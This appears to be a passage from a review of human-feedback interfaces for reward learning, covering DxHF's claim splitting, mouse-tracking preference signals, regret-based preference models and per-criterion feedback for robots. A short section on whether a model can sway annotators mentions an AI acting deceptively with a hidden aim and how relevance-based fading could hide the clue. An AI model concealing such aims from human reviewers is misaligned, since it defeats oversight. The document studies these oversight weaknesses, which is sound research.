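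The tool lays the answers out in a grid and can highlight phrases that recur across answers or words that are unusual in one of them. A new algorithm, positional diction clustering, looks for sentences that serve the same purpose in different answers by grouping those that share many words and occur at about the same point. The grid gives each group its own colour, so a reader can skip a sentence whose equivalent they have already read. Another layout lists each group's sentences one below the other and greys out repeated words.

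Twenty-four graduate students tried both this tool and a plain list. With nine versions of an email, neither was clearly better. With 50 answers, 25 each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, participants found more differences between the two models when they used the tool (p < 0.01). They also spent longer on the task with the tool, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and people who spent longer found more differences, so the tool may have helped partly by keeping them interested. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine answers at once, so the study gives little reason to expect highlighting to help with rankings of that size, at least for texts as short as emails.

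In eight case studies, people brought their own tasks and viewed up to 100 answers at once. One participant noticed that a prompt failed once in 50 tries, which would have broken the web application she was planning. But the highlighting depends on the answers being similar. For someone generating stories and poems, the algorithm found no matching sentences. Another participant, who was looking for ways people might confuse two trademarks, couldn't interpret sentences out of context.

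### Splitting two answers into claims

People who label training data usually compare just two answers, but each may be long. They have to remember the first while reading the second, find the parts that correspond and weigh the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does some of this work for them. It relies on the decomposition principle from 1970s research on judgement, which holds that people often judge more accurately when they break a hard question into parts.

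DxHF prepares each comparison in three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. Its instructions are designed to keep it to the original words, though it occasionally adds or changes some.
2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey.
3. The program links claims from the two answers that have similar meanings, and GPT-4o labels each link with a keyword.

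When the annotator clicks a "decompose" button, the two lists of claims appear between the original texts. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it and the passage it came from. The claims stay in their original order unless the annotator sorts them by relevance. The annotator can close this view to read the plain answers.

Suppose someone asks how to keep cut flowers fresh. Answer A is "Cut the stems at an angle and change the water every two days. People have given flowers as gifts since ancient times." Answer B is "Change the water daily and keep the vase out of the sun, because heat makes flowers wilt." With invented relevance scores, DxHF might produce these claims:

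| Claim in answer A | Link | Claim in answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the water every two days (0.9) | water | Change the water daily (0.9) |
| Cut the stems at an angle (0.9) | | Keep the vase out of the sun (0.8) |
| People have given flowers as gifts since ancient times (0.1) | | Heat makes flowers wilt (0.5) |

The annotator can quickly see that the answers disagree about the water, that only A mentions the stems, and that only B mentions the sun. The claim about gifts has almost faded from view. The annotator still has to decide which advice matters more. They then give a single preference for A or B, as in an ordinary comparison.

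A relevant claim can still be false. If answer B recommended boiling water, that claim would stay dark because it is about keeping flowers fresh. Splitting the text into claims also loses the word "because", which connected the advice to keep the vase out of the sun with the reason for it.

### A simulation with a problem of scale

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea with simulated annotators on 50 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either whole answers or single claims, and the Boltzmann-rational model turned the scores into choices. The simulated annotators agreed with the dataset most often when they ignored claims of low relevance and gave extra weight to linked claims. When β was below 2, every method that used claims did better than scoring whole answers. When β was above 3, these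 methods stopped improving.

The researchers conclude that splitting answers helps people who are unsure. But the paper describes a split answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, while its formulas add them up. If the simulation also added them, part of the benefit may come from the larger numbers. Suppose two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 1, the annotator picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the figure rises to 73%. The larger scores have the same effect as a higher β, even though the annotator understands the answers no better. This advantage would shrink as annotators become more reliable, which is roughly the pattern in the simulation.

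### What 160 people did with it

The study with real people avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person chose the more helpful answer in five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. Participants' choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain display (p = 0.029). Guessing would give 50%. With 800 judgements per interface, DxHF produced about 38 more matches.

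When the researchers excluded participants who gave the highest certainty rating, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). If the researchers dropped all data from the 22 excluded participants, that group must have done about six points worse with DxHF. The group is too small to draw conclusions from, but some participants said that the extra information distracted them, and several preferred the plain display for simple questions.

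DxHF added 18 seconds per judgement on average. Asking more people is another way to use extra time. If three people each agree with the label 61.6% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote agrees with it 67% of the time, about as often as one person using DxHF. The two extra judgements would take longer than 18 seconds, since the study excluded people who answered in less than ten seconds. DxHF therefore seems to take less time for similar agreement, provided that its gain holds for other texts.

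All the comparisons came from ten conversations, which is a weak basis for that assumption. To get them, the researchers removed answers of fewer than five sentences, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as how rock turns into crystal. Matching the lengths was sensible because people tend to favour longer answers. But removing specialist questions left out unfamiliar material, where the paper's introduction suggests annotators need the most help.

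In a further study, 36 people used the full interface and two reduced versions, with three comparisons on each.

| Version | Usefulness (out of 5) | Agreement with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% |
| Without fading | 3.81 | 63.0% |

The ratings differed significantly between versions (p = 0.02), so people seem to value both features. The agreement figures are much weaker evidence, because out of 108 judgements per version, there was only one fewer matching answer without the links and four fewer without the fading.

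### When other people's choices are the truth

Shi and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the labels, and the labels record only which answers other people preferred. Even a careful annotator would sometimes disagree with the labels, as InstructGPT's contractors did with each other.

Errors in the labels can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each label matches the majority's preference 84% of the time, the figure implied by the contractors' rate of agreement. Participants who match 61.6% and 66.3% of the labels would agree with the majority 67% and 74% of the time, so the real gain would be seven points instead of five.

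Siding with the majority is an improvement only if the majority's labels reflect real preferences rather than guesses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without having a real opinion. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Their examples concern harm, though, and people may have firmer views on whether advice about flowers is helpful.

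A list of claims leaves out some qualities of a text, such as its tone. Two letters of condolence can contain the same claims even if one is kind and the other cold. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF suits factual or task-oriented comparisons, not judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant warned of the danger that "you do not read the text as a whole".

### Can the model sway the annotator?

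DxHF also uses one model to identify claims and another to select which ones to fade. Shi and colleagues recognise that this could introduce bias. They kept the wording and order close to the original and left the full answers on screen, but they did not test whether fading a claim changes people's choices. A direct test would show the same two answers to different people, with different claims faded.

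The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about.

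Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the cases the assistant got right and 61.5% of the cases it got wrong. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy to 79.3% on the cases the assistant got right and left it about the same, at 64.0%, on the cases it got wrong. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the cases it got right, but they did significantly worse than people without help on the cases it got wrong. Later, when people had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate overall.

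DxHF is closer to showing evidence, because it gives no verdict. But fading some of the text is a mild recommendation to ignore it, and people may follow even mild recommendations. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a subjective labelling experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a language model's suggestions moved their labels strongly towards those suggestions. They felt more confident but did not work faster.

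Splitting a task into smaller questions can leave out the question that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each problem into an average of about nine smaller questions. People answered those on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on a reading test but did not raise it on a task that involved detecting deception by an AI. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model's questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

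A person using DxHF still sees the whole conversation and makes the final choice, so the main question remains in view. But the fading could hide a clue, such as an odd remark in an answer about gardening that reveals a hidden aim. A model that scores relevance to gardening would probably fade that remark.

People can also pick out the important parts themselves. In the interface from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike in both answers, give reasons, and then choose the better answer. The interface keeps the text whole and doesn't use a model to select the important parts beforehand, but annotators have to read everything. DxHF tries to reduce that effort.

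### Six interfaces compared

Shi offers a reference model, a general scheme for describing feedback interfaces. In this model, the system samples outputs, transforms them into a visual form and displays them, and the person explores the display and gives feedback. The table applies the model to the six interfaces Shi compares. For groupwise comparison, the table lists hierarchical clustering, which Kompatscher and colleagues used, instead of t-SNE, which Shi names.

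| Interface | Sampled outputs | Visual form | What the person can do | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2017 training loop | Clips from the current policy | Two videos | Watch them | One preference, a tie or "can't tell" |
| CLRVis | States from a partly random policy | t-SNE map | View images, draw loops around clusters | Ranking of clusters |
| Interactive groupwise comparison | Clips from the current policy | Ring chart of hierarchical clusters | Choose, watch and edit groups | Preference between two groups |
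| Anthropic's HH-RLHF interface | Two answers from one or two models | Side-by-side text | Read them | One preference |
| InstructGPT's ranking page | Four to nine answers | List of texts | Read them | Ranking |
| DxHF | Two answers from one or two models | Linked lists of claims | Open or close the lists, highlight and sort claims | One preference |

Only CLRVis and groupwise comparison, both made for simulated robots, let people choose what to compare. With the three text interfaces, the system makes that choice.

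DxHF changes the display more than the other text interfaces do, but it collects no more feedback than a plain comparison. An annotator may choose answer B only because of its advice about the water, but the training data will record only the choice. If the annotator also highlighted the passages that mattered, the data would include some of the reasoning. Shi suggests that future interfaces could also collect ratings, corrections and descriptions, though each takes the person more effort.

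### Preferences in the movements of a mouse

People also reveal something about their preferences while they read, without extra effort. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for such signals because, according to earlier work they cite, only 1–3% of users rate a chatbot's answers. They recorded 59 online workers who asked language models about topics of their own choice. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking. The workers also said which answers they preferred.

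Reward models that saw only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55% of the time across 695 pairs. The answers came from widely used models and rarely had obvious errors, which made the preferences hard to guess. A classifier that also used signals such as reading time and how far the person had read was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll through them, while gaze data mattered more for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

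Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much this training raised the average score.

| Source of preferences | Gain in score |
| --- | --- |
| Text alone | 0.12 |
| Text and mouse | 0.35 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |

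Adding gaze data improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, probably because webcam estimates are noisy. The predictions came with confidence levels, which the training method used to give clear cases more weight. The stated preferences had none, so the researchers trained on them with a different method. The low figure for stated preferences therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than people's own choices.

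The mouse signals also depend on the interface. The workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, for example, so a classifier trained on plain text might misinterpret the mouse movements of someone moving between the linked claims in DxHF. The classifier can also score an answer only after someone has been recorded reading it, so every further round of training requires more recordings. Chang and colleagues asked for consent and stored no video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without asking.

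## What do these methods assume about the person, and do the assumptions hold?

To learn from people's rankings of answers, choices between groups of clips or mouse movements, a program must assume something about how their behaviour relates to what they want. Each method also requires the person to do a particular task, as the table shows.

| Method | What the person must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
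| Pairwise comparison | Tell two items apart and weigh all their good and bad points in one choice |
| K-wise ranking | Keep several answers in mind and hold them all to the same standard |
| Interactive reward tuning | Recognise good behaviour from a few clips, read charts, and express the goal through features that someone has already chosen |
| Interactive groupwise comparison | Judge a whole group, spot clips that don't belong in it, and find comparisons worth making |
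| Decomposed text | Judge answers from separate claims without losing sight of the whole |

Several of these demands have already proved hard. Clustering was the least popular type of question in Zintgraf and colleagues' study, experts rated the groupwise tool harder to use than pairwise comparison, and some practitioners gave reward weights the wrong sign. The methods also share the less visible assumptions that people add up rewards, notice what matters, can tell the options apart, and know what they want before anyone asks. Most also assume that one overall verdict is enough.

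### Do people add up rewards?

Reward learning usually applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the rewards that an agent earns during each clip. This ignores how promising the agent's situation was at the start and at the end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. In a task without chance events,

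regret = V(start) − (return during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest return the agent could still earn from a given state. If every action in the clip is the best possible, the regret is 0.

Suppose each step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal five steps away, so that V(start) is −5.

| Clip | Return during the clip | V(end) | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
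| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips have the same return, so the usual formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If people choose by regret instead, with β = 1, they have a 98% chance of picking the agent that approaches the goal. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another that avoids such a crash but gets scraped. The speeding car has the higher return only because its clip ends before the crash.

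The test of the two models used 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had been taught the rules of a delivery game, with the rewards presented as sums of money. Regret predicted their answers better, with an average penalty (the negative logarithm used in training) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties mean that the probability given to a person's answer was typically about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Neither model is therefore very good at predicting a single answer, partly because people could answer "same" and neither formula allows for ties.

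The difference mattered more when Knox and colleagues used the answers to learn a reward. With few answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with many answers both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those comparisons it did worse than acting at random.

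Summed reward has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the model's predictions for clips of equal length, but it can change what the agent should do. If the learned reward gives one point per step instead of taking one away, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Regret avoids this problem because it depends on which behaviour is best. But using regret requires the program to estimate the best behaviour under every reward it considers, and the person to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

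*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when researchers assume that people choose by summed reward, but people actually choose by regret. The learned numbers then describe how each action compares with the best one, so it is a mistake to treat them as rewards.

How much the choice of model matters depends on what people see. The models agree if two trajectories start in the same state, both run until the task is over, and chance plays no part. Interactive reward tuning comes fairly close to this case because it shows whole trajectories. Interactive groupwise comparison uses one-second clips, which can stop just before a fall. A robot getting up from the ground may also earn less reward in its clip than one that has just begun to topple, although most people would prefer the one getting up.

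### Training people to fit the formula

Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with similar games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards summed reward, or a group steered towards regret. The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model.

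| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showed each clip's return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then tested another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

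Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because a program that could calculate them would already have the reward. Teaching people is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that those who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it in a new game.

Closer agreement with a model did not always lead to a better reward. People who learned to add up rewards gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model better than the control group's, but the reward learned from their answers produced good behaviour less often. The researchers attribute this to the model, since answers that follow it may not contain enough information to identify the right reward.

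Changing the question is the easiest option. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked other participants which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers based on regret. In a version of the game with chance events, they also asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to make them consider expected outcomes. This wording shifted answers significantly towards regret, which was not the model the researchers intended.

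Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change only how people express a preference. They could hold the preference fixed because they had taught everyone the reward. Someone teaching a robot to do the splits has no fixed reward, so the wording of the question could also affect what they decide they want.

These results matter less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the models of human preference.

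### Do people notice what matters?

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied how people compare videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table into a bin. Twelve people, few of whom knew much about robotics, judged 36 pairs and then talked through recordings of their sessions. Many found it hard to settle on criteria because they didn't know what the robot could do. One had treated knocking over a can as a serious fault because he thought the robot couldn't pick it up afterwards. He changed his priorities when he saw the robot pick up a fallen can. Another missed a small collision with the table.

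From these interviews and earlier research, Lyu and colleagues drew up a list of 11 features that people care about, such as collisions, speed and smoothness. They then built an interface that draws attention to these features, with buttons that jump to key moments in the videos and a chart showing the feature on which each trajectory is most unusual. The interface shows varied pairs first to give people an idea of the range. Occasionally it repeats an earlier pair, then either praises the person for answering consistently or suggests a break.

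The researchers tested it with 42 people, half of whom used a plain display instead. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| | Plain display | FARPLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 23 min | 31 min |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The differences in consistency and time are significant (both p < 0.01), but the difference in confidence is not. When the researchers later went through the list of features with the 21 people who had used the plain display, 18 said they had overlooked power use, 14 contact force and 8 the can's orientation, but nobody had overlooked collisions.

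Power and force don't show in a video, so watching more carefully would not have helped. But seven people also overlooked speed, which is visible. The two groups gave similar ratings for how likely they were to have missed something, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that people may be overconfident about their labels.

More consistent answers are not necessarily better. If an interface keeps drawing attention to smoothness, people may consistently choose the smoother movement even if they care more about something else. FARPLS picks features for its charts because their values are unusual, which doesn't make them important. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the extra eight minutes would lead to a better robot. It also tested the charts, the order of the pairs and the messages together, so any of them could have caused the improvement.

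The charts in interactive reward tuning serve a similar purpose. The groupwise tool relies on videos, so its users are more likely to miss what the videos don't show.

### Can people tell the options apart?

*DAPPER* (2025) directly tested whether people can distinguish similar robot behaviours. The researchers gave participants a target, so each pair of behaviours had a correct answer, and varied how similar the two behaviours were. People judged about 60% of the most similar pairs to be indistinguishable. When they saw a difference, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. When the behaviours differed enough, participants always told them apart and chose correctly.

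A tool that forces a choice on very similar pairs would therefore collect many guesses. A "can't tell" button avoids this, but the person still spends time watching the clips.

In *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a person sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to distinguish, and gives a preference only for that pair. If people find larger differences in value easier to see, their choice of pair also reveals something about how strong their preferences are.

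An ordinary ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between options are. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. A robot can't tell from this ranking whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. If their values for A, B and C are 10, 2 and 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average and is better than B. If the values are 10, 8 and 0, B is better. Asking the person which pair is easier to distinguish, A and B or B and C, would separate the two cases, because the gamble is better exactly when the gap between A and B is larger.

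Feng and colleagues expect their questions to take less mental effort, and their benchmark experiments suggest that a program can learn from fewer of them. But the person has to look at two pairs of clips to label one pair. People may also find two clips easy to distinguish for reasons unrelated to value. For example, a robot falling to the left looks very different from one falling to the right, but neither fall is better.

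People can also say directly how much better one option is than another. In the user study from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people found a simpler choice slightly easier than answering on a scale (p < 0.01), but the robot learned more from the scale answers.

The problem is worst near the bottom of the tree in groupwise comparison, where groups contain nearly identical clips, and near the end of the search in interactive reward tuning, when a wrong choice does little harm.

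### Do people know what they want before they look?

Preference elicitation usually treats a preference as something that a person already has and a program has to find. Psychologists have long argued that people in unfamiliar situations often construct their preferences while thinking about the question. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, base a system on this view. It learns what a person means by a value such as respect:

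1. The program sorts an agent's trajectories into clusters and shows one from each. The person says whether the agent behaves respectfully, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they could consider.
3. The person responds to the suggestions. If they have changed their mind, they can go back and revise their earlier answers.
4. The program asks about the trajectory it is least sure how to classify.
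5. The language model reads the whole conversation and classifies new trajectories in the person's place.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful as it gathered apples on a farm among other agents. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it could not avoid harm. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios so the researchers could check how well different models predicted that person's labels.

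| Source of the predictions | Respect on the farm | Driving dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue raised accuracy by nine percentage points on the farm (p = 0.002) and by 12 in the dilemmas (p = 0.05). Because the second gain comes from nine people, it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

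The language model was given only four examples per person on the farm and six in the dilemmas. On the farm, people's ideas of respect varied widely. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair of participants used the same set, so a network trained on everyone's labels learned nothing useful. In the dilemmas, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties and eight considered traffic rules, so pooling their labels worked well. The dialogue is most useful when people disagree and there are few labels.

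Using the system also changed some people's minds. Seven of the 21 farm participants went back to revise their answers, compared with one of the nine in the other study. In interviews, five farm participants said they had reconsidered their idea of respect because of features the system had suggested.

Blair and colleagues treat this as evidence that reflection helps people work out their values. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so they might have used a new definition of respect that the system had given them. The model with the dialogue would then have predicted their labels well too, while the model without it would have lacked the new definition. Asking people to label the same scenarios before and after the conversation would show how much their judgements changed, and a second group that talked to a system with different suggestions would show whether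 the suggestions determined the direction of the change.

A preference that forms during the process also makes the data harder to use. A reward model normally treats all of a person's answers as coming from one fixed standard. The early and late answers of the participant who changed his mind about knocked-over cans would have contradicted each other, even though each was sensible at the time.

### Does a map reveal a preference or form one?

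Interactive reward tuning gives people even more opportunity to form a preference, because they start by exploring. The user in the splits example may have wanted straight legs all along or decided on them after seeing bent ones, and the final weights would be the same either way.

Learning what is possible is a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who has never seen the agent do a clean split can't sensibly decide how to weigh a clean split against a fast one. But the map also influences which behaviours people learn about. If a user ruled out part of the map early, an unusually good behaviour there would have had no effect on what they wanted.

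A different layout might have led to a different choice. For example, t-SNE might place two styles of splits side by side, which encourages people to compare them, or far apart, which makes them look like separate kinds of behaviour even if they are similar. The ring chart in the groupwise tool has fixed groups, and its grey lines suggest comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues hid the predicted rewards to avoid influencing people, but the layout, groups and lines could still influence them.

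The evidence for such an effect is indirect. Small changes in wording shifted people's answers in experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and in another study, suggested features changed some people's definitions of respect. Neither study used a map. A direct test would show different people the same behaviours in different layouts and compare the rewards they settle on. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Kompatscher and colleagues ran one.

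How people choose to use a tool may reveal what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot near lava whose user can either correct its path or switch it off. Each response gives information about the reward, and so does the choice between them. In a simulation, a robot that took this choice into account ruled out more possible rewards than one that ignored it, unless the person picked the type of feedback at random. By the same reasoning, a program could learn from which clusters a person opens and which they skip. But if the layout determines where people look first, the program might mistake the effect of the layout for a preference.

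### Is one overall verdict enough?

Even someone with clear, stable preferences may find them hard to express in one choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) considers six ways of giving feedback. The examples below apply them to the splits.

| Type of feedback | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | Give one attempt 6 out of 10 |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two attempts |
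| Correction | Change an attempt so that the legs are straighter |
| Demonstration | Provide a good attempt |
| Description | Give a low value to any moment with bent knees |
| Descriptive preference | Say that straight knees are better than bent ones |

The paper treats each type of feedback as a choice among options and links each option to one or more trajectories. For a correction, the options are the possible changes to the attempt, and choosing one suggests that the changed version is better than the alternatives. This puts very different kinds of feedback into the same mathematical form. But it still assumes that people choose among the options according to reward, and nobody can consider every possible correction.

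Descriptions are useful because they give a reason for a preference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses the example of someone gathering mushrooms, who cares about their colour, shape and weight to different degrees. A choice between two mushrooms doesn't show which of these mattered. In this method, people therefore also state preferences about individual features, and their descriptions are used to work out which features are relevant.

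In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the criteria for comparing robots' attempts at a task. Suppose one robot uses a spatula to move toast to a plate but drops it, while another delivers it safely with its gripper, which is less hygienic. Asking which robot did better overall forces the annotator to weigh hygiene against success. With this method, the annotator can write "hygiene" and "quality of plating" and choose a different winner for each.

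A single reward model learns all the criteria by taking their names as input:

P(A beats B on criterion c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)),

where r(A, c) is the score of trajectory A on criterion c and σ is the logistic function. Because the model builds on a pretrained one that understands language, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related. The policy then learns to imitate recorded trajectories while reading their scores on each criterion. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores.

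Torne and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The "overall verdict" column shows results for the same kind of policy trained on answers about general quality. The last column shows results for a robot that imitated the demonstrations and any successful attempts.

| Task | Separate criteria | Overall verdict | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
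| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

More labels can't explain most of the gap, because the researchers collected extra overall verdicts to match the number of separate ones. Matching was impractical for the shorts, but they still spent more time collecting overall verdicts. The cube task favours separate criteria by design, since an overall verdict can't indicate which bowl the user will want later. Without that task, separate criteria still have a large lead, averaging 73% against 39% for overall verdicts.

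Annotators named their own criteria only in the toast task. In the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the list in advance, so most of the evidence supports judging several criteria separately but is little help in deciding who should choose them. The toast task does have one of the largest gaps, and its annotators used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of videos. But Torne and colleagues reduced these labels to five criteria for training the policy: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

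They also report that as the robot improved, annotators' attention moved from whether it folded the shorts at all to wrinkles and alignment. They attribute this to people writing their own criteria, but the shorts task was one of those with a fixed list of criteria. The result still shows that people's priorities can change during training, even when they don't write the criteria themselves.

Annotators watched each pair once and then gave about five labels, so each label took a little over half as long to collect as an overall verdict. The whole pair took around 2.7 times as long. Collecting several labels per pair may be a good use of time when watching is the slow part, as with long videos, but less so with one-second clips.

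Keeping the criteria apart also let a simulated robot combine behaviours it had never seen together. Its training data contained fast and slow examples of placing a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones for the right. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, it did so faster than in any of the examples. The same policy could switch to the left peg without further training. In another simulation, where the robot sorted two objects into containers, it succeeded 84% of the time with separate criteria and 79% with overall verdicts, a difference well within the margin of error.

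Separate criteria postpone trade-offs but don't remove them. The user has to decide which scores to request, which Torne and colleagues name as a limitation. If the robot can't be both very fast and very careful, someone still has to choose how much speed to give up, and that is much the same decision as setting reward weights.
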